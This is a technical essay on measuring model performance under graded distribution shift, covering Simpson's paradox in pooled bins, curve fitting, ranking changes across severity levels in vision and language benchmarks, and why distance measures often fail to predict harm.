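This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) describes it as a misread average, not a logical contradiction. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses a well-known real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, as a test. Berkeley admitted about 30 percent of women and 45 percent of men, largely because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

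A changing mix can also create a trend where none exists. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this variant Yule's association paradox. If accuracy stayed at 90 percent at the easy hospital and 60 percent at the hard one as severity increased, but the hard hospital's share of the data rose from 20 to 80 percent, pooled accuracy would fall from 84 to 66 percent. This error is easier to miss because evaluators expect accuracy to fall as shift grows.

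The most direct remedy is to use the same sources in the same proportions in every bin. Reusing the same images at every set severity level does this automatically. In other cases, it can require discarding data. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, for example, dropped datasets that lacked a feasible shift at some setting.

Evaluators can instead keep all the data and standardise the weights:

standardised accuracy in a bin = sum over sources of (fixed weight × accuracy of that source in the bin)

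Equal weights recover the 10-point loss in the table, as would any other fixed weights, because both hospitals lose the same amount. If the easy hospital lost 5 points and the hard one 20, equal weights would give a loss of 12.5 points, while weights of 80 percent for the easy hospital and 20 percent for the hard one would give 8. The evaluator should therefore choose weights that match the intended use and report them.

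Weighting can also match examples on inputs instead of source, but this relies on an assumption about the shift. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compared a model's performance on subgroups with its performance on the whole population. When the model did not use group membership, matching on inputs accounted for the differences in average loss only under covariate shift or when the subgroups' inputs barely overlapped.

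A third option is to report each source separately, which also shows whether the model degrades faster on some sources than on others. None of these remedies works when each source appears in only one bin. In Guan and Zhou's study, the two extra hospitals had very different severities, so no weighting could separate the effect of distance from other differences between the hospitals.

### Fitting a curve instead

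Binning treats all batches in a bin as equally severe, with a sudden jump in severity at the boundary between bins. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* lists such implausible steps among the drawbacks of grouping a continuous measurement. Coarse bins also adjust poorly for severity when comparing two hospitals or models, because one may have most of its "severe" batches near the bottom of the bin and the other near the top. *Categorisation of built environment characteristics* cites evidence from epidemiology that adjusting with five or fewer categories leaves some of this distortion, while adjusting with a straight line usually removes it.

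A fitted curve works better than bins when there are many batches spread across the severity range and equal steps on the scale represent roughly equal changes in severity. Numbered levels, like the five in ImageNet-C, often don't meet the second condition. The curve must also be flexible enough to show a sudden drop in performance, which a straight line can't do.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, combined bins with a curve. They scored each damaged image from 0, for no visible damage, to 1, for the loss of all visual information, and then:

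1. Divided the scale into 40 bins of equal width.
2. Calculated the model's accuracy in every bin with at least 20 images.
3. Fitted a smooth curve that can only fall or stay level as damage increases, starting from the model's accuracy on undamaged images.
4. Took the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy if every degree of damage is equally common.

By the same 20-image rule, ImageNet-C covered only 33 to 59 percent of the scale, depending on the corruption. Almost all of its images with Gaussian noise fell in the more damaged half, which affected the ranking of models. Of two versions of ResNet-50, the one that was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise had the lower average accuracy over the full scale.

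A curve constrained never to rise is suitable when severity is the amount of added noise, but not for every estimated measure of severity. It would have hidden the improvement at the farther hospital in Guan and Zhou's study. A smooth curve can also hide gaps in the data, so the plot should include the individual batches or bins.

### Sparse extreme bins

The most severe bin often has the least data. A bin of twenty images can contribute one point to a fitted curve, but it is too small to interpret alone. If a model gets half of them right, the 95 percent margin of error on its accuracy is about 22 percentage points.

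The best solution is to collect or label more examples at high severity. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can merge a bin with its neighbour when it falls below a minimum size set in advance. In the 12-batch example, merging the top two equal-width bins gives 55 percent from two batches, which is still a clear warning but hides the fall to 40 percent. Plotting the two batches as separate points, with their sizes, keeps that information. Dropping them would leave only scores of 84 percent and above. Extending a fitted curve past the most severe batch is also risky, because there is no data there to reveal a collapse.

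## What severity levels show that averages hide

Testing a model at five severity levels takes about five times the work of testing it at one, and averaging the five scores discards most of the extra information. Experiments that control severity give the best evidence of how much that information matters.

### Calibration under growing shift

An early large comparison asked whether a classifier's confidence stays trustworthy as shift increases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of image corruption at five levels each. They compared several ways of getting better confidence estimates, including these four:

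- Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that best fits held-out, unshifted data.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, in this case ten.
- Dropout switches off random parts of one network at test time and averages many runs.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network instead of one value.

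Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption grew. Temperature scaling had a low calibration error on unshifted and mildly corrupted images, but its error rose steeply at higher levels, where ensembles and dropout tended to do better. The single number used in temperature scaling corrects only the overconfidence found on unshifted data. Suppose a network is 85 percent accurate on ordinary images and scaling brings its average confidence down to 85 percent. If heavy noise then cuts accuracy to 50 percent but confidence only to 70 percent, the network is overconfident by 20 points. A calibration test on ordinary images would not have shown this problem.

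The methods' accuracy curves were hard to tell apart on handwritten digits that the researchers rotated or moved by increasing amounts, but their Brier scores differed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. In a two-class task, a 90 percent prediction scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score most. SVI had the lowest accuracy on unshifted digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, under strong shift.

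A third test used 37 million records of online advertisements. The researchers replaced values in the categorical columns at random and raised the probability of replacement to increase the shift. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels, but dropout overtook them once the probability passed 60 percent. Temperature scaling did worse than no correction.

These changes of order were exceptions. Ovadia and colleagues report that the ranking of methods was mostly consistent outside the digit experiments, with ensembles usually first, so an average would usually have been enough to identify the best method. It would have been less useful for deciding whether temperature scaling, which needs only one network, was good enough for heavily shifted data.

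### Choosing a model at one noise level

Li and colleagues' dataset of noisy digits, NoisyMNIST, allows a more direct test of whether good performance at one noise level carries over to the next. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using standard training and more than 20 domain-generalisation algorithms, which try to learn patterns that hold across different sources of data. For each algorithm, they trained 20 models with different settings and random starts, chose the three most accurate at level 4, and tested those three at levels 5 and 6. The table gives average accuracy for standard training and four of the algorithms, using a small convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-50.

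| Algorithm | Small network: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

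VREx on ResNet-50 had the largest fall. Relative to level 4, its accuracy dropped by 50.3 percent at level 5 (32.5 percentage points) and 73.1 percent at level 6 (47.2 points). VREx was already the least accurate algorithm on ResNet-50 at level 4. Spectral decoupling on the same network lost only 5.5 percent at level 5 and 21.7 percent at level 6.

The near-ties at level 4 are more instructive because they gave almost no basis for choosing between methods that were far apart at level 6. With ResNet-50, standard training and spectral decoupling were 0.4 points apart at level 4 and almost 22 points apart at level 6, although the three models from standard training varied a lot at that level. On the small network, CAD was 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 and more than 10 points behind at level 6.

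Chance in the choice of test digits can't explain drops in accuracy this large. Each level uses the same 10,000 digits, so the standard error of one model's accuracy is at most half a percentage point.

To look for a cause, the researchers highlighted the parts of images that most affected the predictions of two models, one from standard training and one from CAD. The standard model relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, but at level 10, standard training was the worst of the algorithms and CAD the best. This explanation fits the sudden fall, since local details remain useful until the noise is strong enough to hide them, but a few highlighted images from two models can't prove it.

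Using larger networks and training on more noise levels each narrowed the gaps between models chosen at different levels, but neither closed them. The researchers found a similar pattern in LowLightCIFAR10, a set of small photographs that they made progressively darker and grainier to simulate photographs taken in poor light.

The falls from level 4 are evidence against testing at a single level rather than against averaging, because an average over all ten levels would have reflected them. But an average could still hide crossing curves like those of the invented models A and B, which both averaged 70. Li and colleagues found real crossings, in which some algorithms did much worse than standard training under mild noise and much better under strong noise.

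### Training on strong shifts

Li and colleagues tested whether training on strongly shifted data keeps models from failing under strong shift. They mixed clean training images with images from a single higher severity level. On NoisyMNIST, models trained on strong noise also handled all the milder noise.

In tests on digits rotated by up to 80 degrees, models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than models trained only on upright digits. Results on LowLightCIFAR10 were mixed. Adding images from level 5 to the training data helped at milder levels, but adding images from level 10 lowered accuracy at milder levels and even on clean photographs. A test at level 10 alone would have made adding the level 10 images look like an improvement.

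The researchers also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions and released in 2021. They kept CLIP's image features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. On clean digits, this did as well as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. At level 1, the mildest noise, CLIP's accuracy fell over 40 points more than the ResNet-50's.

Rotation gave a different curve from noise. CLIP was slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch under mild and moderate rotation, but much better under strong rotation. The researchers suspect that CLIP had seen many rotated objects in training but had rarely seen this type of noise. On photographs of 15 bird species, networks pretrained on ImageNet started slightly ahead of CLIP, and their lead widened as noise increased or resolution fell. The photographs came from ImageNet, which probably gave those networks an advantage.

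In the digit comparison, CLIP differed from the networks trained from scratch in two ways: it was pretrained, and it could not adapt all its weights to digits. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pretraining itself makes a model brittle. Adding level 1 images when training the top classifier sometimes made pretrained models far more robust, which suggests that part of the weakness came from how the researchers had adapted them.

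### CNS-Bench: snow, paint and cartoons

Noise and rotation are easy to grade, but snow is not. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, with a learned word for each ImageNet class as in the study by Vendrow and colleagues, to produce realistic shifts that grow in small steps. For each class and shift, they trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights that moves a picture of, say, a hen towards a hen in heavy snow. The strength of the change is adjustable:

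adjusted weights = original weights + s × adapter

The benchmark raises the severity s from 0, where the picture is unshifted, to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, which gives five levels of shift. The generator builds a picture by removing random noise step by step, and the early steps mostly determine the layout. The researchers therefore switched the adapter on only for the last 75 percent of the steps, so that a hen, for example, would stay roughly in place as snow built up. They covered 100 classes and 14 shifts (eight artistic styles and six kinds of weather or dust), which required 1,400 adapters.

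#### The filter

A strong adapter can destroy the object, leaving a picture of snow labeled "hen". The researchers filter out such pictures with four checks. Two use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches a description of its class, with and without the shift mentioned. The other two measure how much the picture resembles its unshifted version, one with CLIP's image features and one with those of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. They remove a picture if it fails at least two checks.

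On human-labelled images, the filter caught 88 percent of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12 percent of those that did. An earlier kind of filter, which used only CLIP's image-text similarity, caught 90 percent but wrongly removed 36 percent. The images it wrongly removed tended to be hard ones, so a classifier's accuracy appeared to fall less than it really did. With no filter, the drop appeared too large. In a separate human check, about 1 percent of the images in the final benchmark did not show their class.

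#### Ranks and failure points

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers on the resulting 192,168 pictures. The ranking of architectures by lost accuracy changed with severity under the painting style but not under the cartoon style. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the others at a low severity level but more at high levels.

The researchers counted two models as tied if their accuracy ranges, plus or minus one standard error, overlapped. This rule is lenient because two equally good models would appear to differ about 16 percent of the time if their errors were independent, though less often if they tend to fail on the same pictures. Some of the rank changes under the painting style may therefore be chance, but the researchers report that others are statistically stable. They also found rank changes across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast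 corruption, which doesn't involve an image generator.

The order of the models can also change between severity levels when they are ranked by accuracy instead of lost accuracy. The table shows the percentage of pictures that three of the models classified correctly, averaged over all 14 shifts. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, and DeiT3-B is a vision transformer.

| Scale s | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3-B | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
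|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| 1 | 92 | 90 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| 2 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| Average | 89 | 87 | 86 |

CLIP has the lowest average of the three but the highest accuracy at the most severe level. It loses 5 points over the whole range, while ConvNeXt-B loses 14. CLIP's accuracy collapses on noisy digits, but it may hold up better here because web images include plenty of snow and cartoons. However, three of the filter's four checks use CLIP, so the filter may have removed some of the pictures that CLIP models are most likely to misclassify. The researchers avoided filters trained on ImageNet so they wouldn't favour ImageNet classifiers, but this does not prevent a bias towards CLIP.

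A failure point, the scale at which a model first gets a picture wrong, helps show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. Under snow, the number of first failures rose gradually with scale as snow covered more of the object. Under the cartoon style, most failures began near scale 1.5. The researchers suggest that some classifiers switched to "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, the jump depends partly on the list of possible answers, and a classifier without that option might degrade more smoothly. Models also differed under the same shift. With the painting style, failures increased gradually for DeiT3 but jumped at 1.5 for ConvNeXt. Because the levels are 0.5 apart, a failure recorded at 1.5 could have begun anywhere between 1 and 1.5.

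### Language models

Severity is harder to define for text, but researchers tried to define it in several 2026 studies. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school arithmetic problems in seven ways at five levels of severity. Six of the alterations keep the correct answer the same. They include typing errors, irrelevant sentences, unneeded detail and instructions that conflict with the task. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the altered problems. For most kinds of alteration, the level depends on how much the text changed, not on the level requested from the generator.

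Accuracy fell gradually from level 1 to level 4, and the four models stayed in the same order. At level 5 it dropped sharply. The strongest model, o4-mini, scored 98 percent on the original problems and 65 percent at level 5, while gemini-2.5-flash fell from 94 to 46 percent. Much of the drop at level 5 comes from the seventh kind of alteration, which makes a problem unanswerable. Its five levels are five different reasons why, in no order of severity. Level 5 contains the problems with an impossible premise, which o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini flagged only 7 or 8 percent of the time. The mix of problems therefore changes between bins, and plotting each kind of alteration separately avoids this.

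The separate results show a change in ranking that the combined curve hides. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, then weighted accuracy on the altered problems, where problems with more changed text count more.

| Alteration | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
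| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The small model phi4-mini starts 17 points behind gpt-4o-mini but ends 13 points ahead when the problems contain padding. With irrelevant sentences its lead is under 5 points, which could be chance because there are only 100 underlying problems. Golsefid also records a collapse point, the first level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80 percent of its own score on the original problems. gpt-4o-mini reached it at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and level 3 with padding, while the other three models never reached it with either. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current models.

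Larger studies confirm that small changes to a prompt can reorder models, though most did not test graded levels of severity. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that a single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Any swap counts towards that figure, even between models with almost equal scores, and the researchers ran each test only once, so some swaps may be random variation. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around a question disturbed the ranking far more than splitting words did.

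Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of alterations per prompt for two of the models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typing errors increased. Adding many quotation marks caused sharper drops, while extra spaces and line breaks often had little effect. Two models are too few to test whether rankings change with severity.

### When an average is enough

Rankings are often stable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded test questions for 23 language models and compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of models stays in the same order. After changes to sentence structure, τ was 0.99 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.87 on two other benchmarks. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if there were no ties, about one pair swapped places at a τ of 0.99 and about 16 did at 0.87. Both would count as changed rankings under the rule in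 *Brittlebench*.

Some curves are also nearly flat, so an average hides little. *RobustExplain* (2026) tested how well language models explain product recommendations when the user's history contains errors. Over five severity levels, quality declined slowly up to level 4 and recovered slightly at level 5.

If one model beats another at every severity level, it also wins any weighted average of those levels. If their curves cross, the winner depends on the weights. In *CNS-Bench*, the cartoon results fit the first case and the painting results fit the second. Evaluators have to look at the separate levels to tell which case they have, so a published average is more convincing if they have checked for crossings. The studies above don't report how often curves cross in general, and they illustrate crossings more fully than stable cases.

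Even when the ranking of models is stable, an average can hide a severity level at which every model is unusable. It can also hide where a method fails, as kernel mean matching did on the harmful shifts that Amoukou and colleagues sorted into bins. Reporting each level separately helps only if the severity scale is sound, and the estimated severities in the traffic study by Bishi and colleagues were not.

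### What a bin can still hide

A severity bin is itself an average. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on 42 kinds of image alteration at three levels, which gives 378 combinations of model and alteration per level. The benchmark sorts each result by how much damage the alteration did. On a set of questions about images called MMBench, the results were:

| Severity | Benign | Mild | Moderate | Catastrophic |
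|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 304 | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| Mid | 182 | 127 | 60 | 9 |
| High | 94 | 113 | 133 | 38 |

The catastrophic share is 0.5 percent at low severity and 10 percent at high severity, but pooling the levels would put it at about 4 percent. The high-severity bin also contains 94 combinations in which the alteration did almost no harm, so the bin's average accuracy would describe neither these combinations nor the catastrophic ones.

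The people or objects within a bin can differ just as much. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, a method for finding subgroups that lose far more accuracy than average. It compares one source of data with another and doesn't use severity levels. The user decides how large a subgroup must be, and how much performance it must lose, to be worth acting on. SHIFT then uses part of the data to find a subgroup that seems to have lost too much, and tests that subgroup on the rest. Without fresh data for the test, the search would almost always find some subgroup whose apparent loss was due to chance.

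When a model that predicted whether people had public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up 50.6 percent of the Louisiana data. Another model, which predicted unplanned returns to hospital, was moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly poorer patients. The average drop was 6.1 points, but the drop was 15.4 points for a subgroup that made up 41.8 percent of the new patients. If that subgroup had been equally common at both hospitals, there would have been no drop for the remaining patients. This is only a rough guide, since the subgroup's share may well have changed. Still, the 6.1-point average clearly described neither group well.

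SHIFT also looks for the variables behind a loss. At the second hospital, it flagged the number of earlier emergency visits, which the average alone would have given Singh and colleagues little reason to check. They found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, SHIFT no longer found a significant subgroup loss from the change in inputs.

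An evaluator could run the same search within each severity bin, but the search needs a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each source, SHIFT detected a harmed subgroup in 94 percent of runs when the inputs had changed and in 56 percent when the relation between inputs and labels had changed. With only a few hundred examples in a severe bin, the search would miss many such subgroups. For bins of that size, it is more practical to choose a few groups in advance, such as hospitals or age bands, and report each one's accuracy with its margin of error.

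## When measured severity fails to track harm

Evaluators often use estimated severity as a stand-in for harm, assuming that a model will do worse on batches farther from the reference. Larger samples and bias corrections make the distance estimate more accurate, but the assumption can still fail because distance describes only the data, while harm also depends on how the model responds to them. In some studies, distance ranks shifts almost perfectly by harm, but in others the shift with the smallest distance does the most harm.

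### Nine shifts in traffic data

Bishi and colleagues tested the assumption on readings from 1,248 road sensors. Two of their three datasets record traffic speeds, in Los Angeles (METR-LA) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY), and the third records vehicle counts in San Diego (LargeST-SD). In each, they studied shifts to weekends, off-peak hours and sensors in a new area.

The researchers tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two general forecasting models that can predict a new series without further training. Each model forecast a sensor's next 12 readings from the previous 512. Harm is the percentage rise in average error from the reference readings to the shifted ones. The researchers measured severity on the raw readings, using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the KS statistic and the difference in average reading.

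The table gives Wasserstein-1 distances in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they can be compared only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Harm to Chronos-2 (%) | Harm to TimesFM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3 | −35.5 |
| Los Angeles | New area | 5.5 | 18.7 | 20.6 |
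| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4 | −48.1 |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9 | −54.7 |
| Bay Area | New area | 3.5 | −19.9 | −20.1 |
| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7 | −35.2 |
| San Diego | New area | 92.6 | −26.1 | −25.7 |

The off-peak shift had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models' errors fell by at least 28 percent. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset on all three measures, but Chronos-2's error rose by 29 percent.

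Averaged over the two models, the rank correlation between severity and harm was −0.47 for Wasserstein-1 (p = 0.20), −0.25 for KS and −0.41 for the difference between averages. Nine settings are too few to show that larger distances do less harm. But an analyst who investigated San Diego's shifts in order of distance would have reached weekends last.

The weekend shift also changed which model was best. Of the six models ranked on San Diego data, Chronos-2 came second on weekdays and fifth on weekends, when a simple historical average beat both Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Resampling whole days gave a range of 13 to 45 percent for the harm to Chronos-2 and −2 to 20 percent for TimesFM, so the harm to TimesFM could be due to chance.

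### Why a large offset can be harmless

Chronos-2 normalises every window of readings before making a forecast. If x is the window, m its average and s its standard deviation, the model works in three steps:

1. Compute the normalised window z = (x − m)/s.
2. Forecast from z, which gives g(z).
3. Convert the forecast back to the original units: f(x) = s × g(z) + m.

Now add a constant b to every reading. The average becomes m + b and the standard deviation stays the same, so z doesn't change. The new forecast is

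f(x + b) = s × g(z) + m + b = f(x) + b

If the true future value y also rises by b, the error is still |f(x) + b − (y + b)| = |f(x) − y|. But the Wasserstein-1 distance is |b|, so measured severity can grow without limit while the model's performance stays the same.

TimesFM normalises with running averages, which has the same effect. Bishi and colleagues checked the result on both released models. Adding 1,000 to the readings changed TimesFM's error by less than one part in a million and Chronos-2's by 0.78 percent, a change they attribute to low-precision arithmetic.

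This explains how a severe shift can be harmless, but not how a mild one can be harmful. Measuring the distance on normalised windows didn't help either. Across all 18 combinations of model and setting, its correlation with harm was −0.56 for Wasserstein-1 and −0.44 for KS. This may be because these distances ignore the order of the readings. If Saturday's traffic had the same volumes as Friday's but peaked three hours later, the distance would be zero, but a model that expected Friday's timing would still be wrong.

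The derivation also assumes that the window and the future shift together, but on Saturdays in San Diego they don't. The window's 512 readings cover 128 hours, so a window ending at noon on Saturday starts early on Monday and contains mostly weekday traffic. By Sunday, the window includes all of Saturday. Chronos-2's error rose by 67 percent on Saturdays but only 2 percent on Sundays, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

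The harm from a shift also depends on what the model has learned. The researchers trained two versions of Graph WaveNet, a forecaster designed for road networks, on equal amounts of San Diego data, one with weekends and one without. The average weekend error was 15 vehicles per interval for the first version and 29 for the second. The distance between weekday and weekend readings is the same for both, so evaluators can't use it to tell which version has learned weekend patterns. They also can't measure how far weekends are from the full training data of Chronos-2 or TimesFM, because those data aren't public.

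### When some conditions are simply easier

Off-peak traffic may be easier for any method to predict. The three off-peak settings account for much of the negative correlation because they have the largest distances in their datasets and large negative harms. The rank correlation across the other six settings is about 0.14.

For a fuller check, Bishi and colleagues measured each model's skill relative to the historical average, which also does better when traffic is easy to predict. The correlation between distance and loss of skill was 0.02 (p = 0.98). San Diego weekends still had the largest loss of skill of the nine settings. The new area in Los Angeles, where both models' errors had risen by about 20 percent, no longer counted as a failure because the historical average had worsened even more.

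Whether a shift appears to harm a model can depend on the error measure. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's average error fell by 34 percent when measured in vehicles but rose by 63 percent as a share of traffic, because fewer vehicles were on the road. With the relative measure, the correlation between shift distance and harm was −0.12.

The corrected evidence therefore shows no relation between distance and harm, rather than a negative one. With only nine settings, however, a rough 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.02 runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, so a relation in either direction remains possible. The data cover only traffic and two models of similar design. Dividing San Diego's sensors into a different number of areas also changed the new-area result from a gain to a loss. Both models may have seen some of the datasets in training, though this would affect the reference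 readings as well as the shifted ones.

### Comparing different kinds of shift

Distance can be a useful guide within one kind of shift and still mislead when an evaluator compares different kinds. In April 2026, Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, reported an example from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

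1. Divide the English prompts by time, by user group or by place. The user groups depend on how early people started using the service and how often they used it.
2. Train one model on prompts and responses from one part of the data, and a matched model on those from the part where testing will take place.
3. Give both models 100 new prompts from the test part, and have GPT-4o judge which model responds better.

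The researchers created 192 settings and trained 81 models by fine-tuning three open-weight models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 datasets. One of their measures of shift, MAUVE, compares numerical representations of two sets of texts and gives a score near 1 when the sets are very similar. The table gives average MAUVE scores and shows how the model trained on shifted data performed against the matched model.

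| Kind of shift | Settings | MAUVE | Losses (%) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

Random samples of the prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96 against each other. A change of user group looked milder than a change over time by MAUVE and by the study's three other measures, but the loss rate was about twice as high for user groups.

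The contrast is larger than it looks from the loss rates alone. Two equally good models that tied 16 percent of the time would each lose 42 percent of comparisons, so losing 44 percent and winning 37 percent is a small disadvantage. The model trained on another user group lost 87 percent and won 2 percent, so it was almost always judged worse.

Part of this contrast may come from the matched models. For a test in month 7, the matched model trained on prompts from months 0 to 7, which include every month the unmatched model could have used, so the two models had similar training data. In the user-group and place settings, the matched model had data from the group or place being tested and the unmatched model had none. The loss rate depends on both models' training data, while MAUVE compares the test prompts only with the unmatched model's training prompts. The loss rate also differs from harm,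 because it compares two models on the same prompts instead of one model on reference and shifted data.

MAUVE was more useful within a single kind of shift. As the gap between training and test months grew, the prompts became less similar and the loss rate tended to rise. Among the places, California and Tokyo had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77 percent of its comparisons in California, rather than the usual 88 percent.

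There was little variation in loss rate to predict among user groups. Its standard deviation across those settings was only 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the base model, even though MAUVE had a standard deviation of about 0.19. With 100 prompts per setting, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in loss rate of about 3 points.

Differences in data quality can't explain the high loss rate, because the settings include every pair of groups in both directions. If one group had better training data, its model would win in one direction. A control comparing two models trained on separate samples from the same group would show how much of the 87 percent is due to the shift.

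### What a distance over inputs leaves out

Harm can also come from a change that no distance over inputs can measure. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method that separates this part of the harm from the rest.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x under the reference relation between inputs and labels, and let R_Q(x) be its average error under the new relation. E_P averages over the reference inputs and E_Q over the new ones. E_S averages over a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Then

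harm = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

- The first difference is the cost of moving from the reference inputs to the shared ones, under the old relation.
- The second is the cost of changing the relation while the inputs stay the same, which is concept shift.
- The third is the cost of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones, including any that were rare or absent in the reference data.

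In DISDE, the shared distribution gives each input a weight proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its densities in the reference and new data. Evaluators can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from new ones.

Suppose a model's reference data are 80 percent young people and 20 percent old people, and the new data are the reverse. On the reference data, the model is wrong for 10 percent of young people and 30 percent of old people, so its overall error rate is 14 percent. The shared distribution is half young and half old. The table shows three possible sets of error rates on the new data, with the harm in percentage points.

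| New error rates | Reference to shared inputs | Change in relation | Shared to new inputs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young 10%, old 30% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Young 20%, old 40% | 6 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Young 0%, old 20% | 6 | −10 | 6 | 2 |

The inputs are the same in all three cases, so any distance over inputs gives the same severity, although the harm ranges from 2 to 22 points. If the mix of ages had stayed at 80 to 20, the distance would have been zero and the harm would have been 0, 10 or −10 points. Distance also doesn't determine how much harm a change in the inputs does by itself. If the model's error rate were the same for young and old people, changing the mix would do no harm.

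In a realistic example built from census data, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input. It was 70 percent accurate there but only 61 percent accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When they retrained the model on West Virginia's data with education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent. A distance over the original inputs could not have measured the difference in education directly, but one that included education could have. DISDE needs labels from the new data, so it can explain harm but can't predict it from inputs alone.

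Reducing a distance doesn't necessarily reduce harm either. Cai and colleagues also studied land-use classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained with DANN, which makes the model's features for old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the loss caused by a shift in the features but increased the loss caused by a change in the relation between features and labels, and it did no better overall on the new images.

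### Where larger distances did mean larger losses

The evidence that distance from the training data predicts accuracy is strongest when the shifts are similar in kind and cover a wide range. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted images. Two test sets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the model's accuracy on them was 61.06 and 46.99 percent. Two sets with MMD scores of 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53 and 47.73 percent. The study's full results are more favourable to distance than these pairs suggest.

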